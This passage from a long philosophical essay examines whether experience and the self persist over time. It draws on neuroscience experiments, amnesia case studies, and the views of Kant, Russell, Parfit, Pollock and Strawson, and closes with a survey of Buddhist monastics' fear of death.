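If experience is continuous, we might expect something in the brain to last as long as the experience does. Researchers have examined this while testing two leading theories of consciousness against each other. *Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly towards the back of the brain. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

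*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a test that supporters of both theories helped to design. They agreed in advance on what would count against each theory. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Some lay in a brain scanner, others had their brain's magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

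Supporters of integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as people saw the picture. Supporters of global workspace theory predicted a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, with the information stored silently in between.

In the patients, 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain picked up activity that lasted as long as the picture. Activity across the area also continued to carry information about what kind of picture it was. In the prefrontal cortex, many electrodes picked up a burst when the picture appeared, but in the main analysis none of the 655 picked up the bursts that global workspace theory predicts at both the start and the end. A looser search found one, with bursts earlier than predicted. The method could detect the pattern, since it did so at ten electrodes elsewhere. This is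 a serious problem for the theory, because people's experience clearly changes when a picture gives way to a blank screen.

Some results went against integrated information theory. Its supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as people saw the picture, but those areas did not. Information about which way a face was turned also faded after half a second, although the face stayed on the screen for longer.

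Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, had already found a similar contrast in ten epilepsy patients. Activity in visual areas fell by about 80 per cent soon after a picture appeared, but it carried information about the picture for as long as the picture was there. Activity in the prefrontal cortex carried this information only briefly. They concluded that experience may rely on sensory areas if it is continuous and on the prefrontal cortex if it is discrete. But these results can't show whether experience is continuous or discrete, since both kinds of activity occur.

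Neither theory says that experience is continuous when brain activity is steady and broken up when activity comes in bursts. Ferrante and colleagues explain that on global workspace theory, the bursts are separate events but the experience can last from one burst to the next, so even if they had found both bursts, they would not have shown that experience comes in brief flashes. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted steady activity, but Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, wrote that each experience takes up "a hundred milliseconds or so". If he is right, someone who looks at a picture for a second and a half may have around fifteen experiences of it, even if the activity is steady throughout.

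### From frames to subjects

A physicalist could accept any of these results, because brain activity can come in bursts or continue steadily. Whether the brain produces experience in separate frames is therefore an empirical question, and experiments have not yet settled it. There is good evidence that the brain combines events over windows of up to about 450 milliseconds, and some evidence that it samples its input rhythmically. The evidence that experience itself comes in separate episodes is much weaker.

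Even if the two-stage model is right, the frames claim may not be true. Herzog and colleagues say that experiments can't determine whether a percept lasts until the next one or vanishes before then. If percepts vanish, experience has gaps and the frames claim is true. If each one lasts until the next, experience resembles the watch's display, which changes in steps but never goes off. One could call this a series of separate experiences or a single experience that changes in steps, and it is hard to see how an experiment could decide between them.

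If there are gaps in experience, Strawson would have the evidence he needs for his view that human experience comes in short stretches, each a separate experience. The stream version of Dainton's view would face a problem, because streams of consciousness would keep stopping. But Dainton's capacity version and the brain view could treat the gaps as they treat dreamless sleep. Gaps would show that a new subject begins after each one only if a subject cannot outlast its experience, and none of these experiments tests that.

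Frames might also fail to divide experience in the way the new-subject claim needs. VanRullen came to think that different brain networks have their own rhythms, and White treats any frames as features of particular processes, such as visual attention. Suppose frames last 100 milliseconds in vision and 150 in hearing, and the two are out of step. When a frame in vision ends, a frame in hearing is usually still going on. Someone watching and listening would then have few moments when their whole experience ended and another began.

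## How could memory make a series of experiences feel like one subject?

If new subjects keep replacing old ones, nobody notices. People who believe in momentary subjects usually explain this by saying that each new subject inherits memories of earlier experiences and takes those experiences for its own. Hume gave memory a similar role, as did Vasubandhu, who explained it by "seeds" that past experiences leave in the mind. But people who believe in a lasting subject also need to explain why it feels as if it has lasted, since a thing can last without feeling that it has, as a stone does.

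"Memory" covers several processes, some of which retain information for less than a second and others for most of a lifetime. Neurologists and psychologists have described patients who lost one process and kept others, which gives some idea of what each contributes.

### The last half-minute

When a listener hears the third note of a tune, her brain probably still carries traces of the second, since King and Wyart found that traces of one image remain when the next appears. Such traces can make the third note seem to follow the second. They help to make neighbouring experiences seem joined, but they don't by themselves give the listener the idea of an "I" who hears both notes.

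Working memory keeps a few things in mind for some seconds, such as the beginning of a sentence until the speaker gets to the end. In 1985 a brain infection left the English musician Clive Wearing with little more than working memory. In *The Abyss*, Sacks (2007) quotes Wearing's wife, Deborah, describing how each blink brought him an entirely new view. She once found him with a chocolate in his palm, covering and uncovering it with his other hand. He could feel that it hadn't moved, but every time he looked he insisted that it was a new chocolate. A film transcript from Macmillan gives his memory span as 10 to 20 seconds, or perhaps half a minute, depending on distractions.

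Deborah Wearing told Radiolab (2010) that she and others put a diary by Clive Wearing's hospital bed and encouraged him to use it. He would write down the exact minute at which he had first become conscious, have the same feeling a minute later, and write that the last entry should be ignored. *Prisoner of Consciousness* (Wilson and Wearing, 1995) reports that he had believed for over eight years that he had just woken up.

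Wearing had lost the sense of having been awake but apparently not the sense of having existed, though his life may look like that of a series of momentary subjects, each surprised to find itself there. One entry reads, "I awoke for the first time, despite my previous claims." He took the earlier entries to be his own but mistaken. In 1990 he compared his condition to a night five years long, with no dreams, so he thought that he had existed all that time but had been unconscious.

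His amnesia may not fully explain the belief either. Sacks points out that other amnesic patients who find their coffee cup empty make a plausible guess about what happened, whereas Wearing always concluded that he had just woken. Perhaps he had a delusion as well as a very bad memory. Sacks's case studies need some caution, since a New Yorker article by Rachel Aviv, listed under *Oliver Sacks* (2026), reports that he sometimes reshaped his patients' reality in his writing. But Wearing's wife and the psychologist Barbara Wilson also described the main facts about Wearing.

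An even more extreme case is a man known as B., whom the German doctor Gustav Störring described in 1936. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, reports that after a gas poisoning B. could remember nothing new for more than about a second and thought it was still May 1926. Yet Störring found that B. had a clear sense of himself as a continuing person and could finish a sensible task, however long it took. Störring proposed that B. could keep to a task because, at each moment, he could see the goal from the situation in front of him. A half-laid table, for example, shows what to do next even to someone who has forgotten starting to lay it.

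Someone with a one-second memory probably couldn't follow a long question, so the figure may be too low. But if Störring was even roughly right, a person can feel that he has lasted even when his working memory is far shorter than normal.

### Remembering from the inside

Most of us know where we were born as a fact, without remembering being born. Psychologists call this *semantic* memory and contrast it with *episodic* memory, such as remembering last night's dinner as something that happened at a certain place and time. According to *The Phenomenology of Remembering Is an Epistemic Feeling*, the feeling that comes with episodic memory plausibly has three parts. The event seems to be in the past, it seems to be in *my* past, and my present image of it seems to come from my having experienced it.

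Thomas Reid held that nobody can remember a past event without being convinced that they existed at the time. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a patient who seems to show that Reid was wrong.

In 2002 a car hit R.B., a 43-year-old engineer, while he was cycling, and injured his head. Afterwards he could call up scenes from his earlier life whenever he liked, and other people confirmed that the events had happened. But the scenes didn't feel like his. He could picture his family at the beach when he was a child, but it was "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". He vividly remembered studying with friends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but said he "owned" the fact that he had a degree from there and not the scenes. The injury also left him unable to walk for a time, and this upset him less than one would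 expect. "I knew that I once could walk, but it wasn't 'me'," he said.

He had no such trouble with most events after the accident. The older memories came to feel like his own again one at a time, in no order he could see, and after about eight months he seemed to own them all.

James thought that we pick out our own past by its warmth and intimacy, and R.B.'s memories seem to have been accurate but lacked that warmth. Klein and Nichols think that one system supplies the content of a memory and another adds the sense that it is mine. In *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations*, Klein says this sense is added when the person retrieves the memory. This fits R.B.'s recovery, because it is hard to see how the feeling could have come back if the accident had erased it from the stored memories themselves.

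The evidence for the missing feeling is what one man, R.B., said in interviews. He also said that recalling his student days felt like imagining something his parents had described, so he may have been building scenes from facts he knew. The philosopher Rebecca Roache has argued that Klein and Nichols's claims are untenable. Klein replied in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states* (2016) that her reinterpretation was wrong, partly because she didn't know the psychological and clinical literature well enough.

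If Klein and Nichols are right, the sense that a remembered experience was mine comes from how memory works, and it can be absent even when the experience was mine. Presumably it can also be present when the experience was someone else's, as with Devadatta and the birthday candles.

### When recollection goes

Episodic memory also seems to help people think about their own future. A woman who intends to visit her sister on Sunday takes it for granted that she will be the one who arrives. K.C., who had lost all his episodic memory in a motorcycle accident, could not think ahead like this. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, he paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. Asked to describe his state of mind when he tried to think about it, he answered, "Blank, I guess." Yet he understood what the future is. R.B., in contrast, could still plan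 with the help of written lists during the months when his own past seemed to be someone else's.

After his heart stopped and starved his brain of oxygen, a patient called D.B., like K.C., could not recall anything he had ever done. He had also forgotten many facts, and said that the British had discovered America in 1812. But when psychologists twice asked him to rate his own personality, his answers were as consistent as those of healthy people his age and agreed with how other people saw him. He could not do the same for his daughter, though he lived with her. Klein says that he and his colleagues have not yet found a group of patients, including people with Alzheimer's disease, who can't give a stable account of their own character.

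Klein has described D.B.'s sense of himself in two different ways. In 2012 he and Nichols wrote that D.B. had no sense of having existed in the past, and concluded that episodic memory seems essential to the sense of being the same person over time. Two years later he wrote that D.B. clearly did feel that he had existed over time, and only lacked evidence for that feeling. When Klein asked whether he was the same person as before his heart attack, D.B. said he had problems with his memory but had of course lived a long life, and added, "I hope to keep at it."

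D.B.'s answer doesn't settle which description is right. He knew that he was an old man, so even without remembering his past, he could infer that he had lived a long time. It is harder to tell whether he also *felt* that he had existed in the past, as most people feel that they were there at breakfast.

Klein thinks the feeling comes from a sense of being a subject that stays the same whatever it is aware of. His strongest example is Zasetsky, a Russian soldier whose brain injury in battle destroyed most of his memory and much of his sight. He also had trouble feeling where parts of his body were. Still, he complained about what *he* had lost, and worked for years to get some of it back. Klein argues that hoping for a better life implies a sense of oneself as something that continues.

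This shows that a person can lose an enormous amount and keep the idea of a lasting self, but not that the idea needs no memory at all. Zasetsky still had a language, and he knew that he had once been able to do things he no longer could. Klein's explanation also has a gap. If I feel like a subject now, and would have felt exactly the same an hour ago, it doesn't follow that I now feel that I *was there* an hour ago.

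The body probably helps too, since it feels much the same from one minute to the next. James suspected that the warmth of our memories comes partly from this. *Perceptual illusion of body-ownership within an immersive realistic environment enhances memory accuracy* reports an experiment in which people went through an event in a lifelike virtual scene. Those with a coherent sense of having a body relived the event more strongly straight afterwards than those with a weaker sense of it. This advantage faded within a week, so a steady bodily feeling may help more with recent memories than with distant ones.

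### The life story

Over the years, people also connect what they remember into a story. According to *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, this involves leaving things out, grouping similar events, and treating a series of moments as parts of one period, such as "when I was at school". People can then think of forty years as a single life, though they remember only a tiny fraction of that time.

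The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the self is the main character of this story. He compared it to a centre of gravity, which helps us predict whether a chair will tip over but isn't one of the chair's parts. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger's account starts at an earlier stage than storytelling. He thinks the brain makes a model of the whole organism, including its body, feelings and past, to control the organism's behaviour. We aren't aware of the brain building this model, so we don't recognise it as a model, and we seem to be in direct contact with a self.

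If either is right, a life story or a self-model can make a person seem to be one lasting subject whether or not there is one. The story needn't be true. Sacks knew a patient with severe amnesia who constantly invented explanations for what was happening. Within a few minutes he took Sacks for a friend, a customer in his delicatessen, a butcher and another doctor. He was untroubled, and Sacks thought the inventions gave him a kind of continuity that his memory no longer could.

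### Dreading a lecture

Strawson says that his memory of his own past is very poor and rarely enters his present thoughts. He has no sense of his life as a story and very little interest in his past. In his London Review of Books essay, written in January, he says that he is anxious about a lecture he has to give in March. The anxiety is his own and has the usual bodily symptoms. Yet he knows that the human being Galen Strawson will be giving the lecture, while it seems to him plainly false that the inner subject he calls "ME" will be.

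It seems strange to dread something that will happen to someone else. Strawson's explanation is that concern for one's future is an instinct connected with self-preservation, and it doesn't depend on any belief or feeling about who will be there.

He thinks that people differ greatly in this. Some remember vividly and often, make long-term plans, and see their lives as having a shape. Others go from one thing to the next. He places himself closer to the second group and accepts that many people are quite unlike him. The Earl of Shaftesbury was similar. In a passage from 1698 that Klein (2013) quotes, Shaftesbury says that all is well if he carries his character with him, and adds, "The now; the now. Mind this: in this is all."

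Even people who feel continuous may get much of that feeling from outside their own thinking. Strawson describes working in a room for an hour, looking up at the rain on the window and back at the page, with the same pen in his hand. His thoughts jump about, but short-term memory connects them, and his surroundings and body hardly change. He thinks we easily mistake the steadiness of what we are aware of for steadiness in ourselves.

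A person can know about his past and still not feel that he was there. R.B. lost the feeling after an injury and was startled when it came back, while Strawson doesn't have it and doesn't miss it. We can't tell from either man's report whether the same subject was there.

### Kant's elastic balls and Russell's five minutes

James borrowed the elastic balls from Kant, who used them in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) against philosophers who argued that since I am conscious of being the same at different times, I must be a lasting soul. Kant asks us to suppose that a series of substances pass on their states as colliding balls pass on their motion. The last substance would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own, but it would not have been the same person throughout.

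Reid later relied on the kind of evidence that Kant's example undermines. He wrote that he remembered a conversation from twenty years before, and that his memory testified "not only that this was done, but that it was done by me". The last substance in Kant's example could be equally confident that it had done what it remembered, and it would be wrong.

Bertrand Russell went further in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He pointed out that it is logically possible that the world began five minutes ago, with people who "remember" a past that never happened. Nothing that exists now logically requires anything to have existed earlier, so no present memory, photograph or fossil could refute the hypothesis. Russell didn't take it seriously. He thought that, like other sceptical hypotheses, it was logically tenable but uninteresting.

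If the rings of an old tree match the droughts recorded in a parish register, an old world explains the match, while Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago makes it a huge coincidence. That is a reason to dismiss Russell's hypothesis, but it doesn't work against Kant's, on which the past really happened. Reid's conversation took place, somebody experienced it, and each state helped to cause the next. A succession of subjects explains Reid's memory as well as one lasting subject does. His memory can therefore be good evidence that the conversation took place, but it is no evidence that the subject who remembers the conversation is the one who had it.

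A defender of Reid could say that one lasting subject is a simpler explanation than thousands of brief ones. That seems fair if the subject is a brain, since a single brain was there all along. But then the evidence that the subject has lasted is the evidence that brains last, such as scans and anatomy, and memory adds nothing to it.

Kant's and Russell's stories show that we can't tell from the inside whether we are a single lasting subject or a series of subjects. That gives no more support to a series than to a single subject. Some people argue that they probably came into existence a second ago, because everything would seem the same if they had. This is like arguing that a banknote is a forgery because a perfect forgery would look the same.

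A strong feeling of being new, like Strawson's, doesn't show that one's consciousness is new either. Clive Wearing was sure every few minutes that he had just become conscious, even though he had been awake for hours.

### Does memory presuppose identity?

There is an old objection to using memory to explain either the sense of being one person or what makes us one person. Butler held that I can remember only my own experiences. If somebody else had the experience, I don't remember it, however vivid it seems. So to call a state a memory, we must already know that the person who has it also had the experience. Memory therefore presupposes identity, so identity can't consist in memory.

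The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker answered in 1970 by introducing *quasi-memory*, which is like memory but leaves open whose experience it was. Klein and Nichols give the definition that Parfit later used. I have an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if

1. I seem to remember having it,
2. someone did have it, and
3. my apparent memory depends on that experience, causally, in the right kind of way.

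All ordinary memories are quasi-memories, but there could be other quasi-memories. Parfit imagines surgeons copying some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. She then seems to remember seeing Venice, where Paul has been but she hasn't. She quasi-remembers Venice but doesn't remember it. A momentary subject can quasi-remember its predecessors' experiences in the same way, so the memory explanation no longer assumes what it was supposed to explain.

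The philosopher Marya Schechtman objected that we can't simply remove from a memory the sense of whose it is, because the sense that a mental state is mine can't be separated from its content. If Jane seems to remember being in Venice and takes the experience for her own, she is deluded unless it really was hers, and in that case the explanation relies on personal identity again.

Klein and Nichols offer R.B. as a counterexample. His apparent memories were accurate, he could recall them at will, and he didn't doubt that the events had happened, so he wasn't deluded. But the memories came without the sense that they were his, and he took the child on the beach to be himself only as an intellectual conclusion.

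This answers the claim that the two can't be separated, provided that Klein and Nichols have described R.B. correctly. But Schechtman could point out that the memories were from R.B.'s own life, and that he could make sense of them because he knew who the people on the beach were. Jane would not know who Paul's friends were. Klein and Nichols also admit that nobody has said exactly what "the right kind of way" means. Vasubandhu left the same question open when he traced a memory back through a continuum.

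The outcome of this argument matters little to someone who wants to know whether she has lasted. Suppose Butler is right that I can truly remember only what happened to me. Then if I remember yesterday's toothache, I was the one who had it. But to know that I remember the toothache, and don't merely quasi-remember it, I would first have to know that it was mine. So I can't use the memory to establish that I have lasted since yesterday.

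### An illusion for whom?

Klein objects to the claim, made by Metzinger and others, that there is no self to find. If the lasting self is an illusion, it seems that someone must be having it, because an illusion is an experience and an experience needs an experiencer. He quotes the philosopher Uwe Meixner, who thinks it incoherent to suppose that I am an illusion of myself.

The objection has some force against anyone who says that there are no subjects of any kind. Metzinger can still reply that the organism, or its brain, represents itself as having a self, and that no further inner person needs to be deceived. But the objection doesn't apply to Strawson's short-lived subjects, because one brief experiencer is enough to have the illusion. At most, these subjects are wrong about how long they have existed. A subject that began a second ago can mistakenly think it had breakfast this morning,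 just as a newly made copy of the traveller on Mars can think that it pressed a button on Earth.

### Feeling time pass

A related objection is that people feel time passing as well as remember earlier moments, and it seems that a person must exist throughout a stretch of time to feel it pass. If a new subject appeared at each instant, it would have an impression of flow, but nothing in its experience would actually flow.

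People who believe in instantaneous experiences can appeal to the retentional model, on which an experience of a stretch of time needn't itself last any time. Those who find this incredible can say that experiences take time, but that doesn't require a long-lasting subject. Strawson also thinks experiences take time, and he holds that a subject lasts at most a few seconds.

The objector needs something other than memory to join the seconds into a subject that lasts all day. Dainton's phenomenal continuity is meant to do this. Izadifar (2022), in *The Neurobiological Basis of the Conundrum of Self-continuity*, gives an example that might seem to support Dainton's view. Sometimes we wake from a dream and can't remember what was in it, but are still confident that something was going on until a moment ago. He concludes that being continuous with the dreamer doesn't depend on remembering the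 dream.

But a sleeper who forgets what was in a dream may still keep a trace of it, such as a mood or a sense of having been interrupted. If the dream left no trace, it is hard to see what the sleeper's confidence could rest on. If it left a trace, one subject could have dreamed and another could have woken with it, feeling just as confident.

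## Is it only a matter of words whether the same person continues?

Parfit argues that even if we can't tell from memory whether one subject has lasted since this morning, there is no hidden fact that we are missing. His view, which he calls *Reductionism*, is a form of the no-further-fact claim. It holds that a person's existence consists only in a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. Some of his opponents believe that a person is something separate from these, such as a soul. Others don't, but still believe in a further fact.

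Parfit's Reductionism doesn't depend on physicalism. A dualist can also be a Reductionist by holding that a life is just a series of connected events, some of which are not physical.

### From Derek Parfit to Greta Garbo

Most people believe that the question "Will that person be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer. Parfit tests this belief with imaginary operations.

Parfit begins with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A surgeon is going to hurt me, and while I am in pain he will replace my memories and character with Napoleon's. I would still dread the pain, so it seems that I could survive a complete change of mind as long as my brain went on working. Parfit then imagines surgeons who replace some of my cells with exact duplicates. Replacing one per cent seems harmless. Even if they replaced them all, the person who woke up would have my memories and character, so perhaps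 I could survive that as well.

Someone could therefore say that either the same brain or the same mind is enough. To rule this out, Parfit changes both together in a range of cases he calls the *Combined Spectrum*. In the first case, the surgeons do nothing to him. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with different ones, and the person who wakes up enjoys acting, has eyes a little more like Greta Garbo's, and has a few apparent memories of her life. In each later case, they replace slightly more cells. In the last, they destroy Parfit's brain and body and build a replica of Garbo as she was at thirty.

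The person in the first case is Parfit, and the person in the last case clearly isn't. If the question of whether the patient is Parfit always has a yes or no answer, he must survive in one case and die in the next, although the two differ by only a few cells and perhaps one memory. Nobody could ever find out where this borderline was. Interviewing the patients wouldn't help, because somewhere along the range they would stop believing that they were Parfit, and we would have no reason to trust them about it. Parfit finds such a borderline much harder to believe in than the alternative, that in the middle cases the question is empty. If we knew exactly what the surgeons had done and what the patient was like, there would be nothing left to find out.

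The philosopher Roy Sorensen objected that tiny differences can matter enormously. If a rocket is moving only just fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity, a single raindrop could bring it down. Pollock (2020), in *Subjects, Experiences, and the Passage of Time*, replies that the raindrop *causes* the crash, which is a further event. According to a Reductionist, Parfit's death would have to consist in the loss of a few cells, rather than being a further event caused by it, and that loss is too small a change to be the difference between life and death.

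This reply works only for people who already accept Reductionism, because if Parfit had a soul, he would die at whatever point it left. Parfit agrees that there could have been evidence for souls. A Japanese woman might seem to remember living as a Celtic warrior and burying a bracelet beside a certain megalith, and archaeologists might find it there, in ground that nobody had disturbed for two thousand years. If there were many such cases, we might have to conclude that something other than the brain carries memories. But we have no such evidence, and plenty of evidence that memories and character depend on the brain and can fade by degrees. Physicalists can readily accept this part of the argument.

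A physicalist could still believe that personal identity is a further fact. Parfit asks what could make it true that he survives one operation and false that he survives the next. Pollock points out that Parfit's opponents can answer that nothing does, because identity is a basic fact that doesn't consist in anything else. In that case we shouldn't expect to find evidence of where the borderline is. The Combined Spectrum doesn't refute this view, but it shows that people who hold it must accept a sharp borderline between two operations that differ only slightly.

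The same cases arise for animalists, who think that we are organisms. The philosopher Eric Olson holds that an animal can survive losing any organ except the brainstem, which controls its basic functions. But surgeons could replace a brainstem a few cells at a time.

### Why Parfit doesn't think we are momentary

Parfit's conclusion applies to the middle of the range. "The resulting person would be me in the first few cases," he writes. Those cases involve stranger changes than any a listener undergoes during a five-note tune, so on Parfit's view it is simply true that one person hears all five notes. This is true even without a further fact, just as France remains the same country from one second to the next without one.

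However, it is hard to say where the middle cases begin. A sharp line between the cases where Parfit definitely survives and those where the question is empty would be as hard to believe in as the one he rejected. If the line is blurred, there are borderline cases of borderline cases, and so on without end. In 1993 Parfit wrote about this difficulty, "I do not know how to solve this problem."

### Is the question always empty?

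Pollock avoids the problem by denying that there is a line. If a person's existence consists only in physical and psychological facts, he argues, then anyone who knows those facts learns nothing more by hearing whether the person survives. This is as true of the first case as of the middle ones. It is also true from each moment to the next in ordinary life, since people change slightly in even the shortest time. So Pollock thinks "one lasting person" and "a series of momentary persons" are equally accurate descriptions.

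He explains what makes a question empty using an idea from the philosopher Theodore Sider. A disagreement is only about words when each side is right given what it means by those words, and neither meaning fits the world's real divisions better than the other. This may be true of a disagreement about whether *Jurassic Park* is an old film, but it is not true of one about whether the Sun goes round the Earth.

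Pollock imagines people who say "we" where we say "I", because they think of their past and future selves as ancestors and descendants. If you asked one of them what he was doing, he would answer, "We're just working on the thesis." Pollock thinks these people would be making no mistake, and would even be better off than us in one way, because when we say "I" we can't help feeling that our persistence is a deep fact. If we could lose that feeling, "I" would be as accurate as "we". He admits that "I" has practical advantages, since people take more trouble to avoid a pain if they think it will be theirs.

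### Do causes favour one description?

A natural reply is that some descriptions fit the causal facts better than others. Parfit himself says that the red ball on the table is the white ball he once painted only if there was a ball at every point along a path from one to the other, and each ball's existence was partly due to the ball just before it. People are similar, since my present state of mind comes largely from my state a second ago and hardly at all from yours.

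Causal connections rule out some ways of grouping moments together. Dainton imagines that you have a replica with exactly the same sequence of experiences, and that someone lists moments taken alternately from your life and the replica's. Nobody has lived the life those moments make up. But causal connections don't rule out a series of momentary persons, provided that each is the main cause of the next. We can learn from them which moments belong together, but not whether those moments make up one person or many.

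A critic could add that causes usually change abruptly where one thing ends and another begins, as when a bomb explodes. No such change happens from one second to the next in an ordinary life, so saying that a person ends there puts a boundary where there isn't one.

Pollock could answer that the boundaries are like grid lines on a map. Grid lines don't make a map of a flat plain wrong, as drawing cliffs there would, because nobody thinks the lines are features of the land. But if he said this, "a new person every moment" could not mean that anything ends in the way people fear when they think of dying, and anyone alarmed by the phrase would be misreading it.

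The critic is still right that it is easier to explain how someone learned French or recovered from an illness if we talk about one lasting person. Pollock would call this convenience, but people who think good explanations are our best guide to the world's real divisions will see it as a reason to prefer the ordinary description.

Pollock's claim is least plausible at the far end of the Combined Spectrum. If the question is empty there too, saying that Parfit has survived as the replica of Garbo is as accurate as saying that he hasn't. But the surgeons made the replica from records of Garbo's cells, and nothing in Parfit's life helped to shape her. On Sider's account, a rival meaning of a word has to serve roughly the purposes we use the word for, and it is hard to see what purpose "same person" would serve if its meaning covered this case.

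Pollock accepts that he is wrong if Phillips is right that experiences lasting about half a second are more basic than the instants within them, because experience would then not be a series of momentary experiences. He argues that the puzzles about seeing movement that seem to support Phillips's view have a simpler solution. He also rejects Dainton's idea that a felt flow joins one moment's experience to the next, because he thinks it amounts to believing in a further fact. But a physicalist could say that the felt flow is a process in the brain. Pollock would then have to argue that this process can weaken by degrees, as memory and character can.

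### Caring about a future self

In *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907), the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised a question about self-interest that applies to all these views. If Hume is right that the self is only a series of feelings, why should one part of the series care more about another part than about somebody else's feelings?

Parfit calls the view that, without a further fact, nobody has a reason to be specially concerned about their own future the *Extreme Claim*. Butler and Reid used a similar thought to argue against views like Parfit's. They argued that we obviously do have reasons to care about our own futures, so there must be a further fact. Pomona College's *Practical consequences of reductionism* (1999), a set of notes for a philosophy course, treats the Extreme Claim as interesting only when someone uses it in this way. The argument works only if those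 reasons come from identity. Parents have reasons to care about their children without being identical to them, so some other relation could give people reasons to care about their own futures.

According to the *Moderate Claim*, only some of our thinking has to change. Parfit says that the Extreme Claim is "defensible, but so is its denial", and he denies it. He thinks psychological connectedness and continuity are reason enough for concern, whether or not they amount to identity. In one of his stories, a machine that sends a copy of him to Mars fails to destroy him but fatally damages his heart. With a few days to live, he talks by video to the copy, who loves Parfit's wife, will look after his children and intends to finish his book. The dying man and the copy are clearly two people. Parfit argues that the dying man's prospect is still about as good as ordinary survival, though he admits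 that the copy's attempts to console him would not help much.

Since connectedness comes in degrees and weakens over the years, Parfit thinks it isn't irrational to care less about the distant parts of one's life. If a young man ruins his old age for a few good years, we may have to call this wrong instead of irrational, much as if he had harmed someone else. Parfit also thinks that a criminal deserves less punishment if he now has few psychological connections to himself at the time of the crime. These conclusions concern decades, whereas connectedness is nearly complete over a minute, so the Moderate Claim gives nobody a reason to neglect the next minute.

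### Being replaced and not minding

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, goes further than Parfit. In *What counts as death?*, he writes that he stops existing each moment and a new person replaces him, and that his memories create the illusion of a single continuing self. He presents this as how things feel to him and is not confident that it is true.

It doesn't upset him. Because his future selves will share his personality and carry on his projects and relationships, he cares about them much as he cares about friends. He wouldn't mind if a machine vaporised him and built a copy elsewhere, or if he kept losing consciousness while new cells replaced his old ones. He suggests that people who find this horrifying try to believe it for a week. He predicts that they won't be able to stay frightened and will soon behave normally.

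Karnofsky describes his view that a new person replaces him each moment as the same basic idea as Parfit's, but Parfit doesn't say this. Karnofsky reasons that he feels like a different person from the man he was ten years ago, so the man he will be in a minute must also be a different person, only much less so. This confuses Parfit's two kinds of sameness, since a man can change a great deal and still be one man throughout. If Pollock is right, neither Karnofsky's description nor the ordinary one is mistaken, and the feeling of a continuing self is an illusion only if it includes the belief that continuing is a deep fact.

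A more practical objection is that a subject who lasts a second can't have projects. Writing a book takes years, and even intending to write one seems to involve more than what is in someone's mind at that moment. A one-second subject can be in pain, so it has an interest in not being in pain now, but it is harder to see how it could have an interest in a book finished next year, which it will neither write nor read.

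A believer in momentary subjects could compare them to the builders of a cathedral. A mason who works on it for a few months can want somebody to finish it after his death. But the mason had time to learn his trade and come to care about the building, while the one-second subject inherits wishes that are already formed. It might be better to say that the plans belong to the whole series, or to the human being, as Strawson could. Then what has a reason to finish the book lasts for years, and the momentary subject plays no part in explaining why people make plans.

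### Do people who deny the self fear death less?

Parfit reported that his view changed how he felt. In a passage Pollock quotes at the front of his thesis, Parfit says that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his mind. He cared less about his own death and more about other people. Buddhist philosophers have long promised something similar to those who give up belief in a lasting self.

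In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this promise. They questioned Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans who were mostly Christian or not religious. In the first part, 520 people rated how much they would be like their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also said how far they agreed that each person has a core self that never changes. Nearly 1,600 people then completed a questionnaire about what frightened them about dying within a year. Four of its 31 items were about the destruction of the self. The table gives the average scores.

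| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (not religious) |

Of all the groups, the monastics denied the lasting self most firmly and feared its destruction most. Yet 95 per cent of them said that the absence of a lasting self helped reassure them about death. Thirty Buddhist scholars, asked to answer as a good Buddhist should, gave an average of only 2.23 for fear of the self's destruction. On the questionnaire as a whole, the monastics were no more afraid of death than most other groups.

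The researchers also asked people to imagine having a fatal illness and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months. They could take it or give it to a stranger. Among the monastics, 72 per cent said they would keep it even if it would give the stranger more than five extra years, compared with between 26 and 34 per cent of the Hindus and Americans.

Nichols and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did, so a lack of that belief can't explain their fear. The researchers suggest that remembering one's past and imagining one's future produce a sense of being the same person over time, and that doctrine doesn't remove this sense. They quote the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who described his overwhelming grief on finding his mother's bones and seems to remember it as something that happened to *him*.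 But doctrine may remove the belief in a soul that passes from one life to the next, and then death would seem to end the only self the monastics feel they have.

This fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it. They compared different groups at one time, so they can't tell whether Buddhist training increased the fear. Perhaps people who worry about death are more likely to enter a monastery. The monastics' answers about the self may also reflect what they had learned more than what they felt. All of them rated their similarity to themselves in five years as exactly 0, which is hard to believe as a description of their personalities and tastes.

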